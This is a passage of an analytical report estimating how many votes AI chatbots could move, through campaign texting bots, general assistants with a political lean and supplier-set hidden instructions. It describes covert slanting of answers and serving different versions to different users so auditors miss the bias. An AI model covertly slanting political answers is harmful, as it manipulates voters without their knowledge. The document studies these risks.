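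*Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* (Swenson, 2023) describes the first real-world test of a phone-banking tool run entirely by AI. At the end of 2023, a chatbot called Ashley phoned voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania. In a trial conversation, Ashley answered questions about Daniels's positions clearly and accurately but gave false information when the subject changed.

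By 2026 several companies were selling AI systems that hold text conversations with voters. According to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a human usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One vendor, Convos, advises campaigns to keep the first message short and end it with a question, and says its system answers within 30 seconds in any language. Convos worked for 10 campaigns in 2025 and wanted more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that number. It is hard to tell how many campaigns use such systems, partly because the vendors' clients prefer not to talk about it.

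Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, told KERA News that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts, which works out to between 0.5 and 2 long conversations for every hundred people. He also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. These figures are consistent if he counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. Some of the other replies were presumably requests to stop. The rate per person may be higher than the rate per text, since a campaign can text the same voter several times.

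All of these numbers come from companies with something to sell, and they measure activity rather than persuasion. KERA News reports no test, by the vendors or anyone else, of whether the conversations changed anybody's vote. Comparing people who replied with people who did not would be misleading, because the two groups differ to begin with. In the 2018 data that BuzzFeed News described, people who replied were nearly 10 per cent more likely to vote. A better test would randomly assign people who had already replied to either a political conversation or one about something else, as the doorstep experiments did with canvassing.

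Until somebody runs such a test, the survey experiments are the best guide to what the texts could have achieved. By late October, Vector's total had risen to about 35,000 conversations. If each had the effect of the pro-Harris chatbot and a third of that effect lasted until election day, they would have moved about 245 votes. With the larger effect of the pro-Carney chatbot in Canada, the total would be about 580. Both figures probably overstate the persuasion, because short texts persuade less than long replies, and CBS News reports that the systems record what voters care about and only sometimes try to change their minds. The votes would also be split among candidates, unless Vector had only one client.

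The benefit to a campaign also depends on what the chatbot replaces. If a volunteer would otherwise have answered the same voter, the campaign gains only the difference between the effects of the two conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues want researchers to measure this displacement, because nobody can convert the effect of a conversation into an effect on society without it. A campaign with plenty of volunteers may gain mostly convenience, while one with few can have conversations that would not otherwise have happened.

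*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* similarly predicts that AI will affect politics most by letting organizations with few resources produce and monitor more. One example is the campaign of Ace Parsi, the Democrat challenging a Republican congressman in strongly Republican West Virginia. The campaign uses AI to text voters, although Parsi told CBS News that he is "personally pretty against AI".

A chatbot can also lose votes. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, a company that organizes texting for progressive campaigns, told KERA News that people can lead chatbots to make horrific statements, which is especially damaging when the chatbot speaks in the candidate's own voice. Tappin's argument applies to lost votes too. If a screenshot of one bad reply reached a million people, it could easily lose a candidate more votes than 35,000 ordinary conversations had won.

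### Attention and opting in

Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, argues that a persuasive message still has to reach people who have too much competing for their attention. Researchers paid participants to talk to language models, and he doubts that people would respond the same way without payment. He also expects people to limit their exposure to chatbots that disagree with them, as they already do with politicians and news media they distrust. He compares current fears about AI to earlier ones about Cambridge Analytica, a data company that supposedly swung the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum with personalized messages. Later research largely discredited such claims.

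In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay examine the elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote. They conclude that other factors, including politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered much more than AI. These elections are good evidence against the more dramatic predictions made at the time, but weaker evidence about AI texting, which campaigns were still only experimenting with in 2026.

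Text messages seem to answer part of this objection, because they reach people who never asked for them. Josh Justice, who runs the conventional campaign texting company Peerly, thinks it is unethical to let generative AI talk to voters. But he told KERA News that texting is one of the few ways to reach voters directly on a mass scale, because a message stays on the phone and doesn't have to compete in a social media feed. The campaign also doesn't need to pay anyone to take part.

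A voter who receives a text still has to reply and keep replying, and about one text in a hundred leads to a conversation. That is close to the rate for Meta's adverts with a one-dollar payment. Simon is therefore right that attention limits what these systems can do. He also doubted whether people would talk without payment. Tens of thousands have done so, some of them for hours according to Santalucia, which partly answers that doubt.

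Sending more texts will not increase reach proportionally, because campaigns compete for the same attention. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told KERA News that political texts, sometimes five a day, make her "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, who co-founded Tech for Campaigns and once promoted its finding that texting works, now says that overuse has spoiled it. She thinks AI texting might still help with turnout, but she would rather use AI to find new ways of reaching people than to improve one they already hate. Reaching voters may also become harder because Hackenburg and colleagues expect that, as AI improves, digital platforms will check more strictly who is sending messages.

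Disclosure rules could reduce replies further. North Dakota and California require a campaign's first message to say that the voter is talking to a virtual assistant. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. But those participants had already agreed to take a paid survey, so the experiment could not show whether disclosure makes people less likely to answer a text.

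If a campaign in the invented state texted all 5 million voters once and one in a hundred talked to its chatbot, it would have the 50,000 conversations of the original example. If those conversations had the pro-Harris chatbot's effect a month before the election, they would yield about 360 votes. At an assumed price of three cents per text, the campaign would spend $150,000, or more than $400 per vote. To get 20 per cent of voters to talk to the chatbot, it would have to text everyone 20 times, even if the twentieth text worked as well as the first.

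## When the persuader is an assistant people already use

The company behind a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini already has users, while a campaign that wants a fifth of voters to talk to its chatbot has to find them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 13 per cent of eligible UK voters used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their choice at the 2024 general election. If the same share did so in the invented state, 650,000 people would use an assistant this way, 13 times as many as talked to the campaign's chatbot in the original example. Starting 650,000 conversations would cost a campaign about $2.4 million at the $3.68 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid through Meta's adverts.

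An assistant's answers may favour one political side on average, even if nobody intended it. Every conversation then carries that lean, and nobody has to pay extra to spread it. No rival is in the conversation to respond, although users still hear the other side elsewhere.

### Why a shared lean adds up

Suppose the assistant's answers change the votes of 4% of the 650,000 users, or 26,000 people. If the answers err at random, so that each of these people is equally likely to move toward either candidate, about 13,000 move each way and nearly all the changes cancel out. The typical imbalance is the square root of the number of changes, or about 160 votes.

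Now suppose the assistant leans slightly, so that 2.5 users in every hundred move toward one candidate and 1.5 toward the other. The same 26,000 people change their votes, but the favoured candidate gains 6,500 net votes. In general:

net votes moved ≈ *N* × *b* ± √(*N* × *c*)

Here *N* is the number of users, *b* is the average lean in votes per user (0.01 in the example), and *c* is the share of users whose vote changes at all (0.04). With 100 times as many users, the first term grows a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. An assistant that makes many random mistakes can therefore affect a result less than one that is nearly always right but slightly slanted.

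Some mistakes reach many users without favouring a party. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* describes a test of seven chatbots in October 2026 for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. About 6 per cent of their answers on how to vote contained errors that could, for example, make someone miss a deadline. If 1,000 people in the invented state lost their votes this way, and those votes would have split 52 to 48, the margin would change by 40 votes.

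An assistant's lean can also differ between users. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on human preferences reliably echo users' political views. An assistant that encourages Democrats and Republicans equally may make both more certain without changing the net vote much. Only the part of the lean that is the same for all users belongs in *b*.

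### How many people ask about elections

Most figures on chatbot use cover far more than voting. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) cites OpenAI's report of about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in July 2025, but that is a worldwide total for every purpose. About half of US adults use chatbots, and NPR cites a Pew finding that about 42 per cent of those users search for information with them. That is roughly a fifth of adults, and their searches may be about anything from recipes to tax rules. Fewer still use chatbots for news or politics; Zu cites a 2025 Pew survey in which only a small minority of Americans did so.

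In a UK survey of 2,499 adults, 32 per cent of chatbot users had looked for information relevant to their vote. This figure is closer to the one needed for the calculation, but it counts someone who checked a party's tax policy the same as someone who asked whom to vote for. NPR's reports on the 2026 midterms give no estimate of how many Americans decide their vote with a chatbot's help.

Records of actual conversations suggest that elections are a small part of what people discuss with assistants. Zu classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9 per cent of them. In the largest collection, of conversations with ChatGPT models, the share was 3.3 per cent. Elections and voting accounted for 4.8 per cent of those political conversations, or about one in every 630 conversations in the collection.

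The two sources do not contradict each other, because the survey counts people while Zu counts conversations. Someone who asks one question about the election and dozens about other things still counts as a user who sought political information. The collections of conversations also cover many countries and more than two years, most of it far from any election, and their users are not a representative sample. For the invented state, 13 per cent is a reasonable figure for people who ask an assistant anything about the election, but it is too high for people who have a long conversation about the candidates.

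### The direction and size of the lean

Most audits find that language models lean left on American politics. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put 46 policy questions from a large voter survey to 41 models, and every model came out on the Democratic side. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. But when the researchers asked the models how they would vote on bills and compared them with members of Congress instead of voters, the models looked fairly moderate on the main divide between the parties.

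Few users ask an assistant to fill in a survey, so the researchers also gave five newer models political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. Three other language models then classified each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral. The table shows the results for 883 questions.

| Model | Liberal answers | Conservative answers | Lean, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 12.8% | 6.5% | 6.3 |
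| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.4% | 13.4% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.6% | 4.1% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.6% | 2.8% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.9% | 2.9% | 18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.6% | 6.0% | 23.5 |

Most answers from every model were neutral. The exact size of each lean is uncertain because the judges often disagreed and, as language models, may have a lean of their own. But all six rows show a lean in the same direction. Rival assistants with opposite leans could offset each other, but a user who switches between these models would mostly get different amounts of the same lean.

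The direction of an assistant's political lean can change with the country and the task. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, along with how much each issue mattered to them, and had it recommend a party to each voter. They compared its choices with those of a standard formula that picks the party closest to the voter, using experts' estimates of where the parties stand. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke, on the far left, or the smaller BSW. Some of the gap may come from the formula or from using only three issues, but the pattern is clearly not a general lean to the left.

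Part of the lean seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Aldahoul and colleagues found that three models' answers were mostly near the political centre before this training and close to those of strong Democrats afterwards. Developers can therefore influence the lean, and it has changed between versions. In the ChatGPT conversations, GPT-4's answers leaned liberal by 2.1 points, compared with 8.6 for the older GPT-3.5.

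Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published election policies before the 2026 midterms. Anthropic promises to keep investing in making Claude "more evenhanded", and OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias and designs ChatGPT not to nudge users by hiding relevant viewpoints. NPR found no such policy from Microsoft or from SpaceX, which runs Grok, and Meta's policy does not mention its assistant. These policies are statements of intention, and companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, so outsiders have to judge the results from the assistants' answers.

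### Talking to a model with an undisclosed lean

An assistant's political lean moves votes only if users respond to it. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, tested this while Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic candidate. They had 695 registered voters discuss Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but the models' answers favoured Biden whichever candidate the participant supported. A control group of 240 people wrote down their thoughts on political questions instead.

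Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the experiment. Biden's lead in the treatment group rose from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, which would be a large effect for any campaign. However, this measure counts everyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided participant who moved from 50 to 51 adds a whole vote. It also doesn't subtract any change in the control group. Compared with that group, the models moved people toward Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points on the 100-point scale.

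Even the smaller figures are surprisingly high. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, chatbots instructed to argue for Harris or Trump each moved Americans by about 1.5 scale points. It would be odd if models without such instructions persuaded at least as well. Chance may partly explain the high figures, since Potter and colleagues' estimates have margins of error of about 1.4 points.

The models' lean may not have caused the whole shift either. GPT-4 favoured Biden the least of the three models but had the largest effect compared with the control group, while Llama 3 favoured him the most and had the smallest. Several Trump supporters complained about the models' obvious bias and became firmer in their support, while others were partly persuaded by answers that seemed balanced. Among undecided participants, Llama 3 had the largest effect, which is closer to what one would expect if the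 lean caused the shift.

Aldahoul and colleagues ran a larger and more direct test, with 1,523 Americans and newer models. Participants had three-minute conversations with a model about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing or taxes, then said whether they supported each one. For each topic, the researchers chose models that had scored toward the liberal and conservative ends in their own audit. They told some models to argue their side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

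The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect, with an estimate of −0.2 percentage points (a negative number means people moved away from the model's position). Instructions to argue a side added 10.6 points. Participants could not see the model's instructions, so the difference shows how much a hidden instruction can increase a model's persuasive effect.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that any natural effect is smaller than the minimum they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. That is a fair reading for a single conversation, but their threshold corresponds to roughly four percentage points, and smaller effects could still add up across an electorate. The confidence interval is narrower but still extends to about one and a half points in either direction. If the true effect on votes were only half a point, too small for the experiment to detect, 650,000 users in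 the invented state would move 3,250 votes at first and about 1,080 after a month. That is three times as many as the texting campaign in the same state would gain.

A third experiment tested whether different assistants shift people's opinions in different directions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six widely used models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed an assigned policy topic, while a control group talked about travel. On questions about American politics, answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale. This average counts movement in both directions, so most of the movement could cancel out in a national total. The researchers found no reliable differences between the models' effects. If that is right, choosing a different assistant would change little. But with only about 43 people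 per model on each topic, the experiment could easily have missed small differences.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) secretly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a neutral version of GPT-3.5 or one deliberately biased to be liberal or conservative. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could ask the model for advice. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

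Recognizing the bias did not reduce its effect. The results also held for obscure political topics, even though about four fifths of participants began by asking the model what the topic was. But the researchers had instructed the model to be biased, and participants had little at stake in an imaginary city, so the study is better evidence of what a supplier could do than of what ordinary assistants do now.

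### Search rankings as an earlier case

In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson made a similar calculation for search engines. They had undecided voters research candidates on a mock search engine and found that results ordered to favour one candidate could raise that candidate's support by 20 per cent or more. They argued that a company with a dominant search engine could decide close elections without anyone noticing.

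Suppose that 80 per cent of voters use the internet and a tenth of them are undecided and evenly split. If biased search rankings raise the favoured candidate's support in this group by 25 per cent, from 50 to 62.5 per cent, the candidate leads by 25 points there. The group makes up 8 per cent of all voters, so the overall margin changes by two points. As with a chatbot's lean, the same bias reaches everyone who searches, and nobody has to recruit them.

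The 20 per cent figure was generous because Americans were choosing between Australian politicians, as in Epstein's later answer-box experiments. In a version with real voters during India's 2014 election, the increase was closer to 10 per cent, which would reduce the two points to 0.8. Like the answer-box calculation, this one leaves out retention, the field discount and cancellation.

The more basic criticism is that an experiment with invented rankings cannot show that Google's rankings are biased. Google denied ever changing them to influence an election. Epstein later claimed that biased results moved at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He got this figure by combining recorded searches from a panel of fewer than 100 people with effects from his experiments, and did not measure how anyone's vote changed.

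The evidence of a lean is better for chatbots, since several independent audits have found one. The evidence that this lean affects users is weaker. Epstein and Robertson had measured a large effect without showing that the bias existed. Aldahoul and colleagues found a lean in ordinary assistants but could not detect any effect from it.

### Facts, refusals and better choices

There is a good case that assistants will mostly inform voters rather than sway their votes, because people usually come with practical questions. In Zu's data, 65 per cent of political messages asked for information or an explanation, and only 9 per cent expressed an opinion or an argument. This makes open persuasion less likely, but a factual answer can still favour one side through what it includes.

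Assistants also often decline to recommend a candidate. According to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, Gemini frequently refused questions about the 2024 UK election, while ChatGPT and Perplexity generally answered them. In 2026, NPR asked five assistants for recommendations in New York races, and all five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, every assistant except Gemini produced a list.

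Those lists do not necessarily change the net vote. NPR's invented liberal voter got a list of left-leaning candidates and its conservative voter got a list of conservatives, roughly as both would have voted anyway. Matching voters to candidates changes the totals only if its errors help one party more often than others, as they seem to have helped the AfD.

Following such advice could even bring votes closer to what people want. For a slim majority of the German voters, Gemini chose a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and it chose a more distant one for just over 10 per cent. The benefit was greatest among people with little education or little interest in politics. However, the comparison covers only three issues, and people also choose parties for other reasons.

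*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in the UK, in which talking to an assistant and searching the web improved political knowledge equally well. People who ask a chatbot about a candidate would often have searched the web otherwise, so an estimate of the votes a chatbot moves should count only the difference between its effect and that of a web search.

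Hewitt and colleagues found that conversations with the models moved opinions in similar directions to deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues. The control group showed no such pattern. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' influence was broadly beneficial, although the conversations, unlike the polls, did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

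If accurate information favours one candidate, an assistant that spreads it will still shift net votes toward that candidate, and the formula counts those votes like any others. The objection to a hidden slant is strong, but it does not apply to voters who learn something true and change their minds.

### The power of suppliers

Even if today's assistants have little effect, the companies that run them could give them a larger one. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, a short hidden instruction turned models with no detectable influence into effective persuaders. Suppose the supplier of the invented state's assistant instructed it to argue for Harris, and all 650,000 conversations had the effect of the pro-Harris chatbot a month before the election. The effect remaining on election day would be about 4,700 votes, compared with 360 for the campaign that texted everyone, and the supplier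 would not have to pay for advertising.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that winning contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI systems. A company that supplies an assistant also has an advantage even if every campaign can use equally good models, because it already has the audience that a campaign would have to recruit.

Using that power openly would be risky. Anyone can question a public assistant, so auditors would probably notice one that argued for the same candidate in every conversation. Users might then trust it less. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. The same reduction across all users would lower the 4,700 votes to about 3,400, and some people would presumably stop using the assistant.

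A supplier could make the lean harder to spot by giving different users different versions, because an auditor who used only one account would not see what other users were getting. Potter and colleagues estimated what would happen if Biden supporters and undecided voters got the most pro-Biden model and Trump supporters got the least pro-Biden one. Biden's estimated margin in their sample rose from −0.4 to 6.8 points. They chose this combination after seeing how each group had responded, so the estimate probably exaggerates the benefit.

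Choices that look technical can have political effects too. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. Small changes to the questions or the similarity calculation could substantially change its recommendations. Smartvote's users at least answer a fixed questionnaire, but Atkinson and Saproza point out that it is much harder to trace why an assistant recommended one party over another.

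Companies do not control everything their assistants tell voters. Campaigns and influence operations now write web pages so that chatbots will find and repeat them, and if this works, they can reach a company's users without its help. An answer about a candidate may simply reflect "who worked hardest to get into it", Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told NPR.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that small nudges, such as a selective use of facts, can compound into significant influence. This is plausible for people who use the same assistant every day, but none of the experiments with undisclosed leans followed users through months of ordinary use. The suppliers are best placed to run such a study. Their records would also show how many of their users ask about an election, which outsiders have to estimate from surveys.

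## Who takes part and how that changes the average

How many votes a chatbot changes in an election depends on who talks to it as well as how many people do, because some users have more room to change their minds than others. People who already agree with a message are more likely to choose to hear it, a tendency called selective uptake, so most of the conversations with a candidate's chatbot may be with people who already planned to vote for her.

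The effect to use in the calculation is therefore the average among the people who really take part:

average effect = sum over groups of (group's share of participants × effect in that group)

Suppose a conversation raises a candidate's vote by 4 percentage points among voters who oppose her and by 0.5 points among her supporters, by persuading a few who would have stayed at home to vote. In a study with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 2.25 points. If 90 per cent of the chatbot's real audience are supporters, the average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4, or 0.85 points. In the invented state, 50,000 conversations would then move 425 votes at first instead of 1,125.

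Even an audience of only supporters would produce 250 votes, so in this example selection can reduce the total by at most 78 per cent. If supporters and opponents responded equally, the mix would make no difference.

Persuasion experiments resemble the even split because they assign people to chatbots at random. About half of the Americans in the Nature experiment talked to a chatbot that argued against their preferred candidate, which few of them would have chosen to do.

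### Supporters and their room to move

Supporters have less room to move up an attitude scale, since someone at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points. Vargiu and Nai report that the most persuasive chatbot in the large Science study would move opinions by an estimated 16 points on average and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. If half of the participants disagreed, the other half must have moved by about 6 points. At those rates, an audience with only 10 per cent opponents would move by 8 points on average, half the reported figure.

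Votes followed a different pattern in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. The pro-Harris chatbot gained her about 2.1 points among both her supporters and Trump's, apparently by mobilizing hers and persuading his. If the two groups respond equally, an audience made up mostly of Harris supporters would give her as many votes as a mixed one. But the data are also compatible with a difference of about two points between the groups. If Trump's supporters moved by 3.1 points and Harris's by 1.1, an audience of 90 per cent Harris supporters would average 1.3 points.

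Even if conversations gain as many votes per person among supporters as among opponents, an audience made up mostly of supporters changes the margin less. An opponent who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, while a supporter who is persuaded to turn out changes it by one. If all the gains among opponents were switches, 50,000 conversations would change the margin by 1,575 votes with an evenly split audience and by 1,155 votes with an audience of 90 per cent supporters.

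Supporters are worth talking to, but mainly the ones who might not vote. At least half of each candidate's supporters had already said they were certain to vote. Among Harris supporters who were less than certain, the stated likelihood of voting was 5.2 points higher after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot than after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. Among those who were certain, the difference was 0.5 points. The corresponding differences for Trump supporters were 4.0 and 0.8 points. Most people who seek out a candidate's chatbot are probably already certain to vote. The effect may not carry over to other countries. Neither Canadian chatbot detectably raised turnout intentions among its own side's supporters, and only one of the two Polish chatbots did with the standard instructions.

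On policy questions, many of the gains may come from people in the middle. The table shows the chatbots' immediate effects in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, for all participants and for those who had opposed the chatbot's position. The minimum-wage chatbot argued against an increase, so its opponents were people who wanted one.

| Policy | Shift in rating, everyone (five-point scale) | Shift in rating, opponents | Rise in agreement, everyone (percentage points) | Rise in agreement, opponents |
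| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| College fees for undocumented immigrants | 0.48 | 0.55 | 20.3 | 16.9 |
| Toilets for transgender people | 0.21 | 0.35 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Minimum wage | 0.43 | 0.51 | 12.5 | 10.5 |

Opponents' ratings moved further on all three policies, but on two of them a smaller share of opponents switched to support. Chance could explain the differences. An opponent who moves from 1 to 2 on the scale still opposes the policy, because support starts at 4.

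Undecided people could therefore make up for a lopsided audience. If they move by 6 points in the earlier example, and the audience is 60 per cent supporters, 30 per cent undecided and 10 per cent opponents, the average is 2.5 points, which is higher than in the evenly split study. Such an audience is plausible for a general-purpose assistant, because people who don't know whom to vote for have a good reason to ask. It is less plausible for a campaign's own chatbot, because undecided people often pay little attention to campaigns.

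### Do people look for agreement?

According to selective exposure theory, audiences become lopsided partly because people seek out political information that confirms their beliefs and avoid information that challenges them. Responses to the survey behind *Data-Driven Modeling of U.S. Ideological Dynamics* (2025) fit the theory. Conservatives reported seeing mostly political content that matched their views, and liberals reported even more of it. These reports may be inaccurate, because few people can list everything that influences their politics.

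*Partisan Sharing* (2014) examined 12,495 Facebook profiles and nearly 45,000 articles from 37 American news sites. Users mostly shared political news that suited their own side, but this pattern disappeared for entertainment and other non-political news. Sharing is public, however, and people who post only articles they agree with may still read others.

Studies of what people read have found less separation. *Political Polarization in Online News Consumption* (2021) describes work by Gentzkow and Shapiro, who concluded in 2011 that the web was no more polarized than other ways of getting political information. In 2018, Guess found in web-tracking data that a small group of very active partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of traffic to slanted sites. Laboratory studies, however, suggest that selective exposure could have large effects.

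*Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* (2026) compares the climate articles that users in three ideological blocs posted from the same news outlets. At first, users' articles matched those posted by other blocs more often than those posted by their own. Later, only one pair of blocs clearly moved toward posting different articles.

News site audiences are an imperfect guide to chatbot audiences. A newspaper covers much besides politics, while a candidate's opponents have an obvious reason to avoid a chatbot that carries her name. It would not be surprising if 90 per cent of that chatbot's users were her supporters, though such a share would be surprising for a general news site.

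Counting each conversation as a separate person causes a bigger error when a few keen partisans account for many of the conversations, as in Guess's data. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot. One hundred are keen supporters who have ten conversations each, and the other 900 are evenly split and have one each. Supporters make up 55 per cent of the people but 76 per cent of the 1,900 conversations. Multiplying every conversation by the study's 2.25 points gives 43 votes. Counting each person once and applying the right effect to each group gives 21.

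### Panel members and people who click on adverts

Selection can also change the effect within a group, because the opponents who agree to talk may not be typical opponents. In most AI persuasion experiments, the participants are online panel members who are paid to take surveys. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the typical panel member wrote four messages, about 100 words in all. In both of their experiments, at most 3 per cent of those assigned to a chatbot failed to answer the questions afterwards.

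People who came from Meta's adverts behaved differently, even when they expected a dollar for taking part. Of the 248 who took the survey, 59 per cent typed nothing to the chatbot, so they saw only its opening line, which asked for their views and contained no argument. The advert without payment drew 650 clicks but only 55 conversations.

Chen and colleagues also compared the transcripts and concluded that panel members were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people from Meta, but they give no figures. The right correction depends on which explanation is true. If the people from Meta were only less willing to engage, it is enough to count real conversations. Treating all 248 people as participants would overstate the votes moved by a factor of 2.4 compared with counting the 102 who typed something, and by 3.4 compared with counting the 73 who typed at least twice. If those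 who did talk were also harder to persuade, the estimated effect per conversation is too high as well, and the field discount should include the difference.

People who volunteer to talk to a campaign's chatbot could also be easier to persuade than survey panel members. In Rand's peer review file, one referee objected that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, so a real campaign might persuade less. But people also choose whether to talk to a real campaign's chatbot, and they do so without a survey fee. In exploratory analyses, Lin and colleagues found larger effects among Canadians who trusted AI more and smaller effects among older people in Poland. If a chatbot mainly attracts younger people who trust AI, the survey average could underestimate its effect on them, even though it overestimates the effect on everybody who ignored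 the invitation.

### Resentment of AI outreach

Voters might also refuse to talk because they dislike the idea of a machine contacting them for a campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said they would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the stated purpose was to inform or to persuade them.

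The chatbot did not measurably change people's willingness to take part. On a seven-point scale, the change was 0.02 points in the United States and −0.03 in the United Kingdom, with a margin of error of about 0.2 in each country. Willingness was low for both humans and chatbots, averaging 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in the United Kingdom, below the midpoint of 4.

People did think worse of the campaign, however. The table shows how the use of AI changed their answers, again on seven-point scales.

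| Measure | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How acceptable the outreach is | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative opinion of the organization responsible | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Feeling that the outreach threatens their freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.27 |

An openly persuasive purpose had similar negative effects to using AI, and it made people feel much more strongly that the campaign was threatening their freedom. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected persuasion by AI to provoke a worse reaction than the two effects combined. They found no sign of this in the United States, and in the United Kingdom the effects partly overlapped. Using AI did the most damage when the campaign only wanted to inform people, so a campaign cannot avoid resentment by making its chatbot neutral in tone.

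These results suggest that using AI will not reduce reach much, at least at first. But it could lose votes among people who never reply. Suppose a campaign in the invented state texts all 5 million voters and has 50,000 conversations, which gain it 2.1 points, or 1,050 votes. If the text loses the candidate one vote for every 4,700 of the remaining 4.95 million people, the campaign has gained nothing. It is unclear whether the text would lose any votes. The experiment did not measure votes, and a campaign has few votes to lose among people who already oppose it. A fair comparison would also subtract any resentment that a text from a human causes.

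The experiment is weaker evidence about selective uptake, because every description came from a campaign that disagreed with the participant. Without a friendly campaign for comparison, we can't tell how much of the low willingness was due to disagreement. Participants also read about a conversation instead of receiving a real invitation. But one result suggests that chatbots could attract a different audience from canvassers. In the United Kingdom, the more people usually avoided political conversations, the more they favoured the chatbot over the human when deciding whether to take part. The American results were in the same direction but could be due to chance.

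### Where selection matters most

Selection should shrink the total most for a chatbot on a candidate's website or app, where visitors come by choice and know whose side it is on. If 90 per cent of them are supporters, as in the first example, its conversations move only 38 per cent as many votes as the study's average implies, and the number of opponents who switch falls by four fifths. The same can happen in a referendum. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues before the Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs, 209 of the 501 participants already strongly supported legalization. A "yes" chatbot that attracted mainly such people would have had almost nobody to win over, although the effects were large among the other participants.

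Text messages reduce the problem because the campaign decides who gets them, but recipients still decide whether to reply. Suppose the campaign texts 2.5 million supporters and 2.5 million opponents, and 1.5 per cent of the supporters but only 0.5 per cent of the opponents have a conversation. Supporters then make up three quarters of the 50,000 participants. The average effect is about 1.4 points, which gives 688 votes instead of 1,125. If the campaign texted only the opponents, it would have a quarter as many conversations but still gain 500 votes. So a campaign that wants to win people over can offset much of the selection by not texting its own supporters, if it knows who they are.

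The estimated effect of a banner or advert that appears whether or not people want it needs little correction for who chooses to see it, although people can still ignore it. The same is largely true of a general-purpose assistant with an undisclosed lean, because people use it for other reasons and cannot choose it for a political slant they do not know about. That could change if assistants became known for their politics and users sorted themselves accordingly. But a moderate imbalance among users has little effect on the average. If 60 per cent of the people who asked the assistant about the election already supported the candidate, the average effect in the first example would fall from 2.25 to 1.9 points.

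## When opposing persuaders cancel out

So far, only one candidate in the invented state has had a chatbot. Her opponent can buy the same service, perhaps from the same company, and use it to win votes back. If both sides have equally persuasive chatbots and use them equally, the two effects cancel out, however good the technology becomes. Zaller made the same argument about ordinary campaigns. The chatbot experiments lend it some support, as reflected in the title of a Cornell University press release, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (AIhub, 2026).

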